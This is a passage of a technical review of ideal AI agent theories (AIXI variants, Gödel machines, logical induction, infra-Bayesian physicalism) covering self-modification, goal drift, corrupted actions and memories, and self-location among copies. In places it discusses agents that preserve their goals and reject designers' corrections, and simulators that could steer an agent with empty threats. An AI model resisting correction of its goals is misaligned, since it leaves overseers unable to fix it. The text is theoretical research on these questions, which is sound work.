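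The simpleton gambit also undermines a common test of whether an agent learns to act optimally. The test compares the agent's choices with those of an agent that knows the true world, given the same history. A learner could pass by turning itself into a simpleton at the first step. Because both agents are given the same history, the better-informed agent would be treated as having done the same, and the two would make identical choices from then on. Orseau and Ring found no replacement for this test that was free of problems.

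A realistic agent therefore protects its intelligence only as far as intelligence serves its goal. In the upgrade case, it would even accept a slower version of itself with a different goal if the change brought enough reward.

### Small errors over many replacements

An agent that can benefit from faster code does not optimize perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose expected discounted utility at the start is within ε of the best achievable. Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step. They prove that if the agent can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

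$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a factor of γ. The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first term grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ to the power *t* − 1 times δ at the start, so the starting agent can approve a replacement that will do very badly later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

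| Step | Largest possible loss from then on | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

With γ = 0.99, the same starting error takes until step 918 to reach the maximum.

By contrast, if an agent optimizes perfectly but its knowledge is slightly wrong, its loss does not grow with time, because at every step it rejects any replacement that looks worse according to that knowledge. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, measured from any step. If its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, it loses at most 1.65.

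Starting with a slightly wrong goal is therefore less dangerous than being slightly careless in choosing successors. If the agent in the upgrade case accepts ten similar offers in a row, the chance that its original goal survives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Once the goal has changed, the new version judges the next offer by the new goal, so nothing tends to restore the original one.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do so badly. The growing loss is harmless to someone who really cares less about later steps, since its discounted total never exceeds ε. The loss matters if the designers care about the distant future and discounted it only to make planning easier.

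### Estimating the value of added resources

To accept a useful upgrade, an agent also needs an estimate of what it would gain. It cannot simulate what it would compute with twice the hardware, because the simulation would need the extra hardware. Hibbard's *self-modelling agent* uses its past record instead. At step *t*, it gives the action it took at each earlier step *i* the score

$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

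The numerator is the discounted utility that followed the action. The denominator scales it up because the record stops at step *t*, so that a constant utility gets the same score however recent the action was. The agent learns a model that predicts these scores from its actions and prefers the action with the highest predicted score. If adding memory was followed by better results in the past, the agent learns to value memory. Kim and Lee's AIQI also predicts returns directly from actions, though not for this purpose.

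Hibbard intends the utility function to come from human values, which creates a further risk that an upgrade could raise the agent's scores by making people easier to please. The agent therefore evaluates the same events twice, once by the values people held before the action and once by those they held later. If the events score higher by the later values, under whichever of three tests the designer has chosen, the action gets no credit.

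In the upgrade case, this agent would switch if similar speed-ups had raised its scores before. It would count changed goals against the upgrade only if they had already lowered its scores. If one speed-up in a hundred changes the goal, there is about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) that a record of twenty speed-ups contains no such change. The method also gives little guidance about the first upgrade of a new kind.

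### Requiring a proof

Everitt and colleagues describe a stricter design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It begins with an ordinary program for its task and searches for proofs while that program runs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code and what it knows about the world. To make a change, it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better replacement.

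The machine can value speed because its axioms cover how long its own computations take. If the other numbers in the upgrade case follow from its axioms, it needs to prove only that the chance of a changed goal is below 40 per cent, not that the upgrade will preserve its goal. If it can't find such a proof, it keeps its present code, even if the upgrade looks promising.

Proofs run into trouble when the new version will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal system *T* proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with more computing power. It reasons as follows:

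1. It cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it must show in general that they will be safe.
2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves that action safe.
3. To conclude that the action will be safe, it needs the principle that if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this principle for a given action only if *T* already proves that the action is safe.

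The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that the successor's actions are safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the axiom that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 100 can then approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, but the chain ends after 100 replacements. An ideal agent that is supposed to improve without limit therefore can't rely on this method.

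Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, examine agents that require proofs, using a model similar to Orseau and Ring's space-time one. They warn that an agent can fail to approve obviously good changes if its reasoning about its successors is too weak, while reasoning that is too strong becomes inconsistent and may lead it to approve obviously bad ones. Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* illustrates the danger of too much trust. An agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If each version can prove that the next will ensure the button gets pressed, each leaves the job to the next, and the button is never pressed.

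Logical induction avoids part of the obstacle by giving up certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can trust its own later probabilities without knowing the reasoning behind them. It can therefore trust a faster copy of itself that reaches those probabilities sooner, and this trust does not weaken from one generation to the next.

But the theorem covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of a successor with a different algorithm, and it holds only in the limit of long reasoning. It also concerns beliefs rather than goals, so a faster copy could be excellent at judging what is true and still pursue different goals from the original.

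### What each ideal prescribes

Only some of the ideals give a running agent an answer to the upgrade case:

| Theory | Prescription | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none: it is indifferent to the change of code | assumes that it will carry out its own plan |
| Reflective AIXI | unclear | has unlimited computation |
| Self-predicting AIXI variants | switch if the predicted later actions earn more reward | speed has no value in itself |
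| Space-time embedded intelligence | none for the running agent; the designer should choose a first program that switches if this raises expected utility | needs the designer's beliefs about the world |
| Logical induction | none | is a theory of belief, not action |
| Boundedly rational inductive agents | none for a single irreversible upgrade | learn by testing advice in many rounds |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | switch if this lowers the worst-case loss | the answer depends on what the loss counts |

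Wyeth and Hutter leave open how to treat recursive self-improvement in reflective AIXI, which has no use for faster code. If the agent plans all its later actions, it is also ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense, whatever its hypotheses can represent.

An agent that predicts its own actions is closer to a realistic one. It can consider a universe in which its actions follow one rule before the upgrade and another afterwards, and it judges the result by the rewards it expects. However, Meulemans and colleagues leave self-modification out of their requirements. The agent may also refuse a good upgrade because it starts out distrusting its later self and never learns otherwise, which is also why it stays on land in the islands example.

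The definitions of infra-Bayesian physicalism imply that whether an agent should accept the upgrade depends on its loss function. An agent that wants gliders judges the upgrade by the worst case for the gliders, as it would any other action. A selfish agent cares about the runs of its own program. If it is certain that the new version would always give the same outputs, it loses nothing by switching, because running the new version also counts as running the old one. If the outputs differ, the switch ends the runs it cares about, which under the monotonicity principle can never be an improvement in itself. With either loss, an agent that followed the theory's rule exactly would already have the best policy and would gain nothing from speed.

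### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that computation is unlimited. If an agent with unlimited computing power is indifferent to an upgrade, that is no evidence that a limited agent should refuse it. A better test would be a small world with fixed hardware, where slow and fast programs can replace one another and a program's running time affects what happens. Orseau and Ring's space-time definition already covers such a world, because in it the world computes the agent and can modify it. Someone would have to specify the world, find the best starting program, and check whether limited versions of the other ideal agents accept the same upgrades.

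When an agent is part of its environment, it might be hard to say which changes are upgrades to the agent. Tětek and colleagues use a dualistic model partly because self-modification may be impossible to define without a clear boundary between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring's definition doesn't need that boundary, since it scores the whole sequence of programs, but a rule for a running agent needs some way to distinguish the agent's successor from other effects of its actions.

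The other missing piece is a theorem about long chains of replacements. In Tětek and colleagues' result, losses can grow because only the starting agent has to be nearly optimal. If every version were within ε of the best achievable from its own first step, the loss from any of those steps onward would be at most ε. The theorem would have to show that a limited agent can recognize successors with this property and still accept useful upgrades. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this for proof-based agents, while logical inductors have self-trust but would also need a theory of action.

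No such theorem would show whose goal should count. The 40 per cent threshold in the upgrade case is calculated as if the present goal were correct. If the designers think they may have written the wrong goal, changing it might be an improvement, but an agent that judges every successor by its present goal will reject some of the corrections they want it to accept.

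## Where they part on tampered memory and corrupted actions

An agent can refuse an upgrade, but it cannot choose whether heat flips a bit in its memory or an engineer rewires its motors. The best-known objection to AIXI concerns such changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses allows an event in the world to alter its computations.

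### The anvil argument

Hutter replies that dualism did people little harm, since for much of history they believed in a soul separate from the body and still mostly avoided injury. Critics answer that pain protected them, and that people who cannot feel pain sometimes maim themselves.

Engineers could give AIXI a substitute for pain. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about these objections, describes Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and press a reward button when it acts well, so that its rewards start to fall as it lifts the anvil. But the dialogue says AIXI would still be confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. This training might therefore protect it from anvils but not from a strong magnet that could corrupt its memories.

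Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, and if AIXI counts rewards as Leike and Hutter proposed, it expects no further reward after the output stops. It can therefore represent something like its own death. It is harder for AIXI to predict in advance that the anvil would cause this, because a program that fits an uneventful past and also stops when the anvil lands is longer than one without that exception, so it starts with less weight. Every learner has trouble predicting dangers it has never met. People manage by generalizing from lesser injuries, and AIXI might be able to do the same.

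### Two ways to go on after a flipped action

People infer that thinking is physical when a surgeon's electrode changes what a patient does. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn this from similar treatment. Wyeth reports that they eventually realized they disagreed because they were using different definitions of AIXI.

The standard definition of AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward from the start. This determines what AIXI does after any history its policy could produce, but not after an action it would never have chosen. One extension keeps the record of actual actions and chooses the best continuation. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, where the friend's blunders are not evidence about the rules of the game.

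The other extension ignores the recorded actions. It goes back to the first step and recomputes what AIXI would have done, given the percepts *e* that it remembers:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent then acts as if *a*\* were its real past. Wyeth and Hutter devised this version, which Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

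Suppose a robot can press a green button, which gives a reward of 1, or a red one, which gives a reward of 0. A camera shows which button goes down. Whenever a lamp is lit, an electrode swaps the robot's choice before the robot records it.

| Step | Lamp | AIXI's choice | Recorded action | Button that goes down | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | green | green | green | 1 |
| 2 | off | green | green | green | 1 |
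| 3 | on | green | red | red | 0 |

The version that trusts the record concludes from step 3 that it pressed red and got the reward that red always gives. Hardened AIXI recomputes its choice as green, so it concludes that it chose green while the lamp was lit, but the red button went down.

Under the ordinary hypothesis, the button that the agent presses goes down 99 per cent of the time. The swap hypothesis agrees when the lamp is off, but when the lamp is on, it predicts that the other button goes down 99 per cent of the time. If the swap hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.001, step 3 raises its weight to 0.09 for hardened AIXI. A second flip raises it to 0.91, and from then on the agent presses red whenever the lamp is on, which makes the green button go down. For the version that trusts the record, step 3 lowers the weight to about 0.00001, because the record shows the red button going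 down after the agent pressed red, as the ordinary hypothesis predicts.

The difference arises only because the electrode acts before the robot records its action. If a faulty motor swapped the buttons afterwards, the recorded action would be green, and both versions would learn about the fault as they would about any odd feature of the controls.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem makes this precise. Let *f* give the probability that an intended action *a* turns into an actual action *a*′, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. For any environment μ, define a second environment that takes intended actions as input and does the corrupting itself:

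$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i\le t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that produce them. The theorem states that for every sequence of percepts,

$$\Pr(e_{1:t}\mid\text{hardened AIXI in }\mu\text{, corrupted by }f)=\Pr(e_{1:t}\mid\text{AIXI in }\mu_f)$$

Hardened AIXI in a world that tampers with its actions therefore has the same percept probabilities and expected reward as ordinary AIXI in a world whose rules include the tampering. This is because hardened AIXI's intended actions depend only on the percepts, so summing over the actual actions gives the definition of μ_f.

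If μ and *f* are computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses. Hardened AIXI then handles corruption as well as AIXI handles any other unfamiliar rule, but no better. The theorem also holds for any other deterministic policy, so it depends on the recomputing, not on anything specific to AIXI.

Wyeth answers the anvil argument by proposing that engineers tamper harmlessly with the agent's hardware before deploying it. Hardened AIXI would then favour environments in which physical damage to a certain machine interferes with the agent's choices. The simplest such environments apply the same physics everywhere, so in them, crushing the machine would interfere with those choices permanently. This informal argument assumes that the agent generalizes from small faults to a fatal one, and nobody has calculated how many small faults that would take.

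The agent's hardware computes its actions even when nobody interferes, but Wyeth thinks the agent is unlikely to conclude from this that its choices never matter and that it is only watching. Wyeth's reason is that recomputing *a*\* predicts the undisturbed actions perfectly, while predicting them from the physics of the machine is very hard. The agent should therefore end up believing that it controls its actions in just the situations where it does.

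Hardened AIXI still cannot believe that its choices come from a physical machine. It learns about its hardware only from faults, and seeing computers might never lead it to suspect that it is part of the world. A real version would also have to approximate the best actions. If it gained computing power, it might regard its earlier mistakes as corrupted actions and seek more computing power to prevent new ones. Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would do this.

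### The robot in the radioactive building

Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case to Wyeth. A robot has to clean up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose cleaning a contaminated room is worth 1, wrecking its equipment is worth 0, and working in the corridor is worth 0.6. In the room, radiation makes the robot wreck the equipment half the times it tries to clean.

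If plain AIXI keeps the actual record, it correctly learns that cleaning gives a reward of 1 and wrecking gives 0. It plans to enter and clean, expects a reward of 1, and goes in, but gets 0.5 on average. Even after a hundred visits it makes the same plan, because its forecasts for both actions are accurate and its plan contains only the action it intends to take. As Wyeth puts it, the robot would keep going back, planning to "just behave properly" this time.

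Self-reflective AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. Once it has seen that it cleans on half of its visits, it values entering at 0.5 and stays in the corridor. Hardened AIXI reaches the same value by treating the failures as a property of the room.

Wyeth considers cases like this a better test than Soares's box of prizes, which reacts to heat from the agent's computing. A program that controls its own computing would soon learn that long calculations produce heat. The real difficulty for plain AIXI would arise if the heat made it act against its plan.

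Wyeth gives conditions under which self-reflective AIXI's value estimates for all its actions converge to the true values. A reflective oracle must be able to compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and the corruption must give every action at least some fixed chance of occurring. The agent then explores because its actions are corrupted, whereas Kim and Lee had to add exploration deliberately.

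The hardened and self-reflective agents differ when corruption is predictable. When the lamp is lit, the electrode always turns green into red, but self-reflective AIXI still selects green because it ranks actions as if they will take effect. It can learn to avoid situations in which the lamp is lit, but it won't select red to get green. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants when it is in control. That defence is reasonable for random faults, but when the corruption is predictable, the self-reflective agent gives up a reward that hardened AIXI would collect.

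Predicting its own actions also makes self-reflective AIXI trust itself less. It may stay out of a safe room because it expects to misbehave there. Hardened AIXI avoids this problem because it plans its later actions.

### When the world writes the memory

Hardened AIXI reconstructs its past from stored percepts, which helps only if those percepts are genuine. Orseau and Ring drop that assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). They keep the agent's program fixed but let the world rewrite the agent's memory at every step, and the agent treats whatever it finds there as its history. They call a memory *true* if it gains exactly one action and one observation per step and its earlier contents never change, and *counterfeit* otherwise.

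A deterministic agent can detect some false memories by recomputing its past actions, as hardened AIXI does. If the memory lists an action the agent would not have taken, the memory is false. This test works only because Orseau and Ring assume that nothing corrupts the actions themselves. If both memory and actions can be corrupted, the agent cannot tell from a mismatch which fault occurred.

Other tampered memories also pass the check. Suppose the agent acts normally for ten steps, then the world erases the last five from the agent's memory, changes the latest remaining observation, and repeats the cycle. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500, and the world has tampered with its memory 100 times. Every action in the memory is still one the agent would have taken. The world has also received the agent's responses to observations the agent no longer remembers.

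An agent with a reliable clock could detect the missing steps, but not a complete forged history of the right length. Consider two worlds, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. An agent that maximizes reward and an agent that tries to predict its observations both eventually settle into predictable behaviour in each world. Because this behaviour is predictable, a third world can write a full history of zeros, replace it with a full history of ones at the next step, and keep switching, filling in the correct actions each time.

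Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would be much harder to deceive. If a forger could always predict the agent's actions, there would be two worlds that differ only after actions the agent never takes, and the agent could never tell them apart. That would contradict an earlier result that such an agent learns which world it is in. An agent with a clock could therefore be deceived only finitely often. They do not claim a full proof, and they note that the argument may fail if a forger can turn a real history into a false one by some simple rearrangement, without predicting anything.

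Encryption offers no general way out. The agent can encrypt its memory only if the world lets it write there.

### A world where only random agents do well

Orseau and Ring's most surprising result uses a very simple world. At each of the first two steps, the world gives no reward and writes "nothing" in the agent's memory. It also records which action the agent took at the second step. From then on, if the agent repeats that action, it gets no reward and its memory again reads "nothing". If it does anything else, it gets a reward of 1 and its memory reads "reward".

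A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory reads "nothing", so it repeats its second action forever and never earns anything, however intelligent it is. An agent that picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin earns ½ per step on average. Orseau and Ring give the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right only for two actions. With ten actions, a random agent repeats the forbidden one a tenth of the time and earns 0.9 per step on average.

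Other random policies do even better. Suppose the agent has two actions, X and Y. When the memory reads "nothing", the agent takes X with a small probability and otherwise takes Y. When the memory reads "reward", the agent always takes X.

| Chance of X after "nothing" | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 |

The agent most likely took Y at the second step, so X is probably the rewarded action. The agent eventually finds X by chance and then keeps choosing it. No policy is best by this long-run measure, because a smaller chance is always better until it reaches zero.

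AIXI never needs randomness because its memory grows at every step, so it never faces the same history twice. An embedded agent might face the same history again, and a source of random bits that the world cannot edit would then be more useful to it than extra intelligence.

### How likely is this memory?

An agent that knows its memory may be false needs a probability for finding itself with memory *m*, although it does not know how many steps have passed. For worlds that ignore its actions, Orseau and Ring propose

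$$\rho^*(m)=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_q w_q\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here *w*_q is the weight of world *q*, and the inner sum covers every step *t* at which that world would produce *m*. The factor γ_t gives earlier steps more weight so that the total stays finite, and Γ is the sum of these factors.

To choose an action well, the agent has to simulate its later self. That later self will not know its own past, so it has to simulate all the earlier selves it might have been. This leads to a regress, which Orseau and Ring avoid by averaging over every possible sequence of actions.

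That solution ignores what the agent knows about itself. Suppose its actions are 0 and 1, and its memory is a string of twenty ones. One world copies the agent's actions into its memory, and another writes ones whatever the agent does. If the two worlds have the same initial weight, the formula makes the copying world about a million times less likely, because only one of the 2²⁰ possible action sequences is all ones. But if the agent's policy is to always choose 1, both worlds would certainly produce this memory. Orseau and Ring themselves suspect that there is no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

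### What the other ideals imply

In their paper on space-time embedding, Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognize that something could alter its memory. Under their definition, a memory edit is like any other change the world makes to the program, so the best first program protects its memory whenever the protection is worth the extra bits it takes. For example, if each stored bit flips with probability 0.1, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to 0.028.

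For logical induction, the consequences have to be derived from the definitions, and they depend on what the edit changes. If someone alters the recorded prices of finitely many past days, the algorithm's later prices still satisfy the criterion, because any trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely many days of trading. A false entry in the list of proved sentences does lasting damage, because plausible worlds must agree with everything on the list, so the reasoner can never reconsider the entry. The same is true of a forged camera reading, unless the reasoner records only that its memory now contains the reading and stays unsure whether the camera produced it.

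A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs also does not extend to whatever a damaged machine will later report. The philosopher Briggs argues more generally that people should trust their future beliefs only as far as they expect to update properly. Suppose a claim has probability 0.5, and honest inquiry is equally likely to move this to 0.95 or 0.05, with good reason in either case. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will instead implant a belief of 0.95 whether or not the claim is true, then the claim's probability today, given a later belief of 0.95, should be only 0.87. With a 1 per cent chance of tampering, it should be 0.94. Briggs concludes that people who are nearly certain they will update properly can trust their future beliefs almost fully.

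In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel reject a rule that would make an agent responsible for copies of itself with fake memories, arguing that an agent must trust its memory in order to learn. In their theory, a policy determines the agent's action after a history only if the world has actually run the agent's program on all the earlier parts of that history.

Under this condition, some of Orseau and Ring's forged memories count as real and others do not. A complete false history that the world writes all at once does not count, because the world never ran the agent on the earlier parts of it. But suppose the world erases five steps from the agent's memory and changes one observation. The altered memory counts as real, even though the agent has lost part of its past, because the world has run the agent on every earlier part of what remains.

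The condition also does not help an agent detect a forged memory, because the program receives the same input and responds the same way whether the memory is genuine or forged. When the theory scores a policy, it treats the response to a forged memory as unspecified and assumes the worst case, so acting sensibly on a forged memory does not raise the policy's score.

### Tests that could decide between them

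Part of the disagreement is about definitions, as Wyeth and Hutter discovered. The rest could be tested in a small simulated world, by introducing faults at different points in approximations of each agent. The definitions predict the following:

| Fault | AIXI that trusts its record | Hardened AIXI | Self-reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a motor swaps actions after the agent records them | learns to compensate | learns to compensate | learns to compensate |
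| something swaps actions before the agent records them | never learns | learns to compensate | learns to avoid the situation |
| something changes stored percepts | treats them as genuine | treats them as genuine | treats them as genuine |

To settle the anvil argument, someone would need to prove a bound on how many harmless faults hardened AIXI must experience before it avoids a fatal one. The bound would have to hold for a natural prior, since a contrived prior could make almost any agent reckless.

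No theorem can guarantee that an agent will detect edited memories in every world, because any deterministic agent without a clock fails in the erasing world. It would be more achievable to prove how much of the agent's hardware has to be safe from tampering. A clock lets an agent detect erased steps, and a random source lets an agent succeed even when its memory always reads "nothing". Nobody has shown what would be enough against a forger who can predict the agent.

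The two approaches would still differ on which cases to score. Kosoy and Appel leave out the agent's responses to forged histories to make guarantees about learning possible. Orseau and Ring's designer has to count those responses, because a program with a forged history still affects the world. The designer's scoring is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to switch a machine on.

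## Where they part on self-location and copies

A theory that scores an agent's responses must first specify which part of the world is the agent. A complete description of a world could list every particle at every moment without showing which ones make up the agent. If several parts of the world fit what the agent knows about itself, the agent also has to divide its belief among them.

### The cost of a pointer

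A universal mixture settles self-location implicitly, through the weights it gives its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs one stream of percepts. Such a program can simulate a whole universe and then output what one camera records, but it must contain instructions for finding the camera. These instructions make the program longer, which lowers its weight.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the cost explicit. One program, *q*, generates a universe, and another, *s*, extracts a single observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, Hutter selects the shortest:

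$$(q^*,s^*)=\arg\min_{q,s}\bigl\{\ell(q)+\ell(s)\;:\;o^{sq}_{1:t}=o^{\text{true}}_{1:t}\bigr\}$$

Here *o*^{sq} is the stream that *s* extracts from the universe of *q*, and ℓ is length in bits.

If the length of *s* were not counted, useless theories would rank best. A very short program can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of any finite universe, but locating that record takes about as many bits as writing it out. A program that runs all other programs does better. Finding our universe in its output only requires specifying the program for our universe, so the resulting theory is a fixed number of bits longer than ordinary physics.

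Locating an observer within our universe takes far fewer bits than describing its physics. Hutter estimates 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits for one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a simple program for known physics would take about 160,000 bits, and the shortest one perhaps a tenth of that.

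But *s* also has to describe how the observer perceives, for example how light on a sensor becomes a string of bits. The 111 bits don't include this description, which Kosoy considers monstrously complex. Hutter and Kosoy can both be right, because pointing to a camera may take few bits even if translating physics into its pixels takes many.

### One copy or 1,024

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the world contains one copy of the agent, and on tails it contains 1,024 copies in identical rooms. Each copy can take a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 100 on heads. Whether it should accept depends on how it counts:

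| What counts | Probability of tails | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| each world that contains the agent | 0.5 | refuse |
| each copy, weighted by the probability of its world | 0.999 | accept |
| each program that points to a copy by its number among the copies | 0.5 | refuse |
| each program that points to a copy by its place in the world | 0.999 | accept |

Whether AIXI counts a world once for every copy of the agent depends on how its programs pick out a copy. Online critics have argued that it does count this way, so that worlds with a single copy hardly affect its choices. Suppose there is one copy if a coin lands heads and 1,024 if it lands tails. Picking out one of the 1,024 copies by number takes 10 bits, so each program on tails has 1/1,024 of the weight of the program on heads, and the number of copies cancels out. If programs instead pick out a copy by its location, and this takes 33 bits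 on both heads and tails, then tails has 1,024 programs of the same length as the single program on heads. Tails then gets 1,024 times the weight, as the critics claim.

AIXI's mixture contains both kinds of program, and the shorter kind dominates. To number the copies, a program must first describe what counts as a copy. If that description takes far fewer than 23 bits, the extra copies make almost no difference. If it takes far more than 33 bits, which seems likely for any complex agent, the critics are right. Even then, extra copies that programs locate with 33-bit pointers can multiply a world's weight by at most 2³³, because there are only that many pointers.

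### Wherever the source code runs

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a physicalist agent finds itself by looking for its own source code. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent starts from a description of the universe that favours no observer. It searches this universe for places where its code runs, and it should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

Under the bridge transform, a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, for example, if the physical world would differ depending on which hand the code lifts in response to seeing one.

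The test detects whether the code runs on an input but not how many times, so in the coin toss 1,024 identical copies count no more than one. Kosoy defends this by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies. If someone moves them into the same room and then replaces them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, it is unclear when two copies became one. The same doubt about how to count copies arises if someone makes a computer's wires thicker.

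This is a good objection to any rule that needs an exact number of copies. It is weaker against a mixture of programs that point to places, because such a mixture needs no boundary between copies. If a computer calculates every byte twice, there are more places to read the same percepts. But anyone who accepts this must also accept that thicker wires can make an observer's experience more probable.

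A physicalist agent does count copies with different histories separately. Kosoy and Appel propose a loss for selfish agents that depends only on the best-off copy. If one copy is happy and 1,023 are suffering, the agent's loss is that of the happy one. They call the details of this definition somewhat arbitrary, but something like it is required by the monotonicity principle, under which extra computations can never make things worse.

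### Beliefs that simulators could control

Christiano's simulators could mislead a dualistic agent because their record of simulated percepts may need a much shorter pointer than a real camera does. The agent may never discover that the simulators' predictions are false. Filan pointed out that they could threaten a terrible outcome if the agent ever departs from a certain policy. The agent would then always follow the policy and never find out that the threat was empty. Kosoy agreed and added that systems that only make forecasts are also vulnerable, because a forecast can have irreversible consequences before anyone discovers that it is false.

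However, the simulators' advantage is probably smaller than the difference between the two pointers suggests. If they simulate many agents, their pointer must also specify which record to read. Choosing among a million simulated agents takes 20 bits, which reduces a 100-bit advantage to 80. The simulators keep a large advantage only if they can identify a fairly small number of agents worth influencing.

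Without bridge rules, an easily described record no longer gives an advantage, but the simulators remain. They run the agent's source code, so a physicalist agent that searches their universe will find itself there. The weight it gives each universe then depends on how simple that universe is. If the laws of the simulators' universe are 20 bits shorter than ours, a simplicity prior gives their universe about a million times the weight of ours. The argument therefore shows that physicalism removes one large source of false confidence, but not that it makes the agent safe from simulators.

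Kosoy hopes for a stronger result. She conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, but dualistic agents do not meet this condition, because each has a prior over its own percepts. If Kosoy's conjecture holds, an AI system could conclude that it was in a simulation only if its user, given the same evidence, should conclude this too.

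She also told Filan that some dualistic agents might discover physicalism by themselves. AIXI can't, because the hypothesis that it exists wherever its code runs would have to include that code, and no finite program computes AIXI. An agent might manage it if it has access to a computer that can run a short version of its code. Physicalism would still help researchers understand what such an agent had come to believe.

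### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

When copies meet, an agent's view of where it is affects what it should do. Suppose two identical agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose AIXI has learned that the other player's move depends only on earlier rounds, and expects that player to cooperate this time with probability *p*. If only the present round matters, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

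Whether AIXI would learn this about a copy of itself is less certain. In one of the environments it considers possible, the other player copies AIXI's move in the same round. Two identical agents that break ties in the same way always make the same move, so they never see evidence against this environment. If AIXI gives it more than half of the weight, AIXI cooperates, but in the mistaken belief that its move causes the other's. The known theorems do not determine which belief AIXI would come to hold, because two AIXIs have no grain of truth about each other.

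The agents of Meulemans and colleagues can cooperate without that mistake. Their beliefs are about whole universes, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. In one example, two such agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability α that the other runs the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the agents cooperate if

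$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

Here *m*_k is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect *k* times in a row against a defector. Each matching round is evidence that the two policies are the same, because identical policies are certain to match, while independent ones match only by chance.

Suppose policies that defect forever have a prior weight of 0.05, and half of the remaining policies would cooperate for the first time in each successive round. Then *m*_k is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ, and the agents behave as follows:

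| Prior probability of an identical policy | Rounds of defection before both cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.04 | they defect forever |

Once two copies start to cooperate, they never stop. If the other player is not a copy and defects in the first round in which the agent cooperates, their moves differ, which rules out identical policies. The agent loses one point and defects from then on.

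Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes implies a large α, because a universe with two identical agents needs only about half as long a description as one with two different agents of similar complexity. More generally, they measure how closely an agent's policy π and its environment ν are linked by

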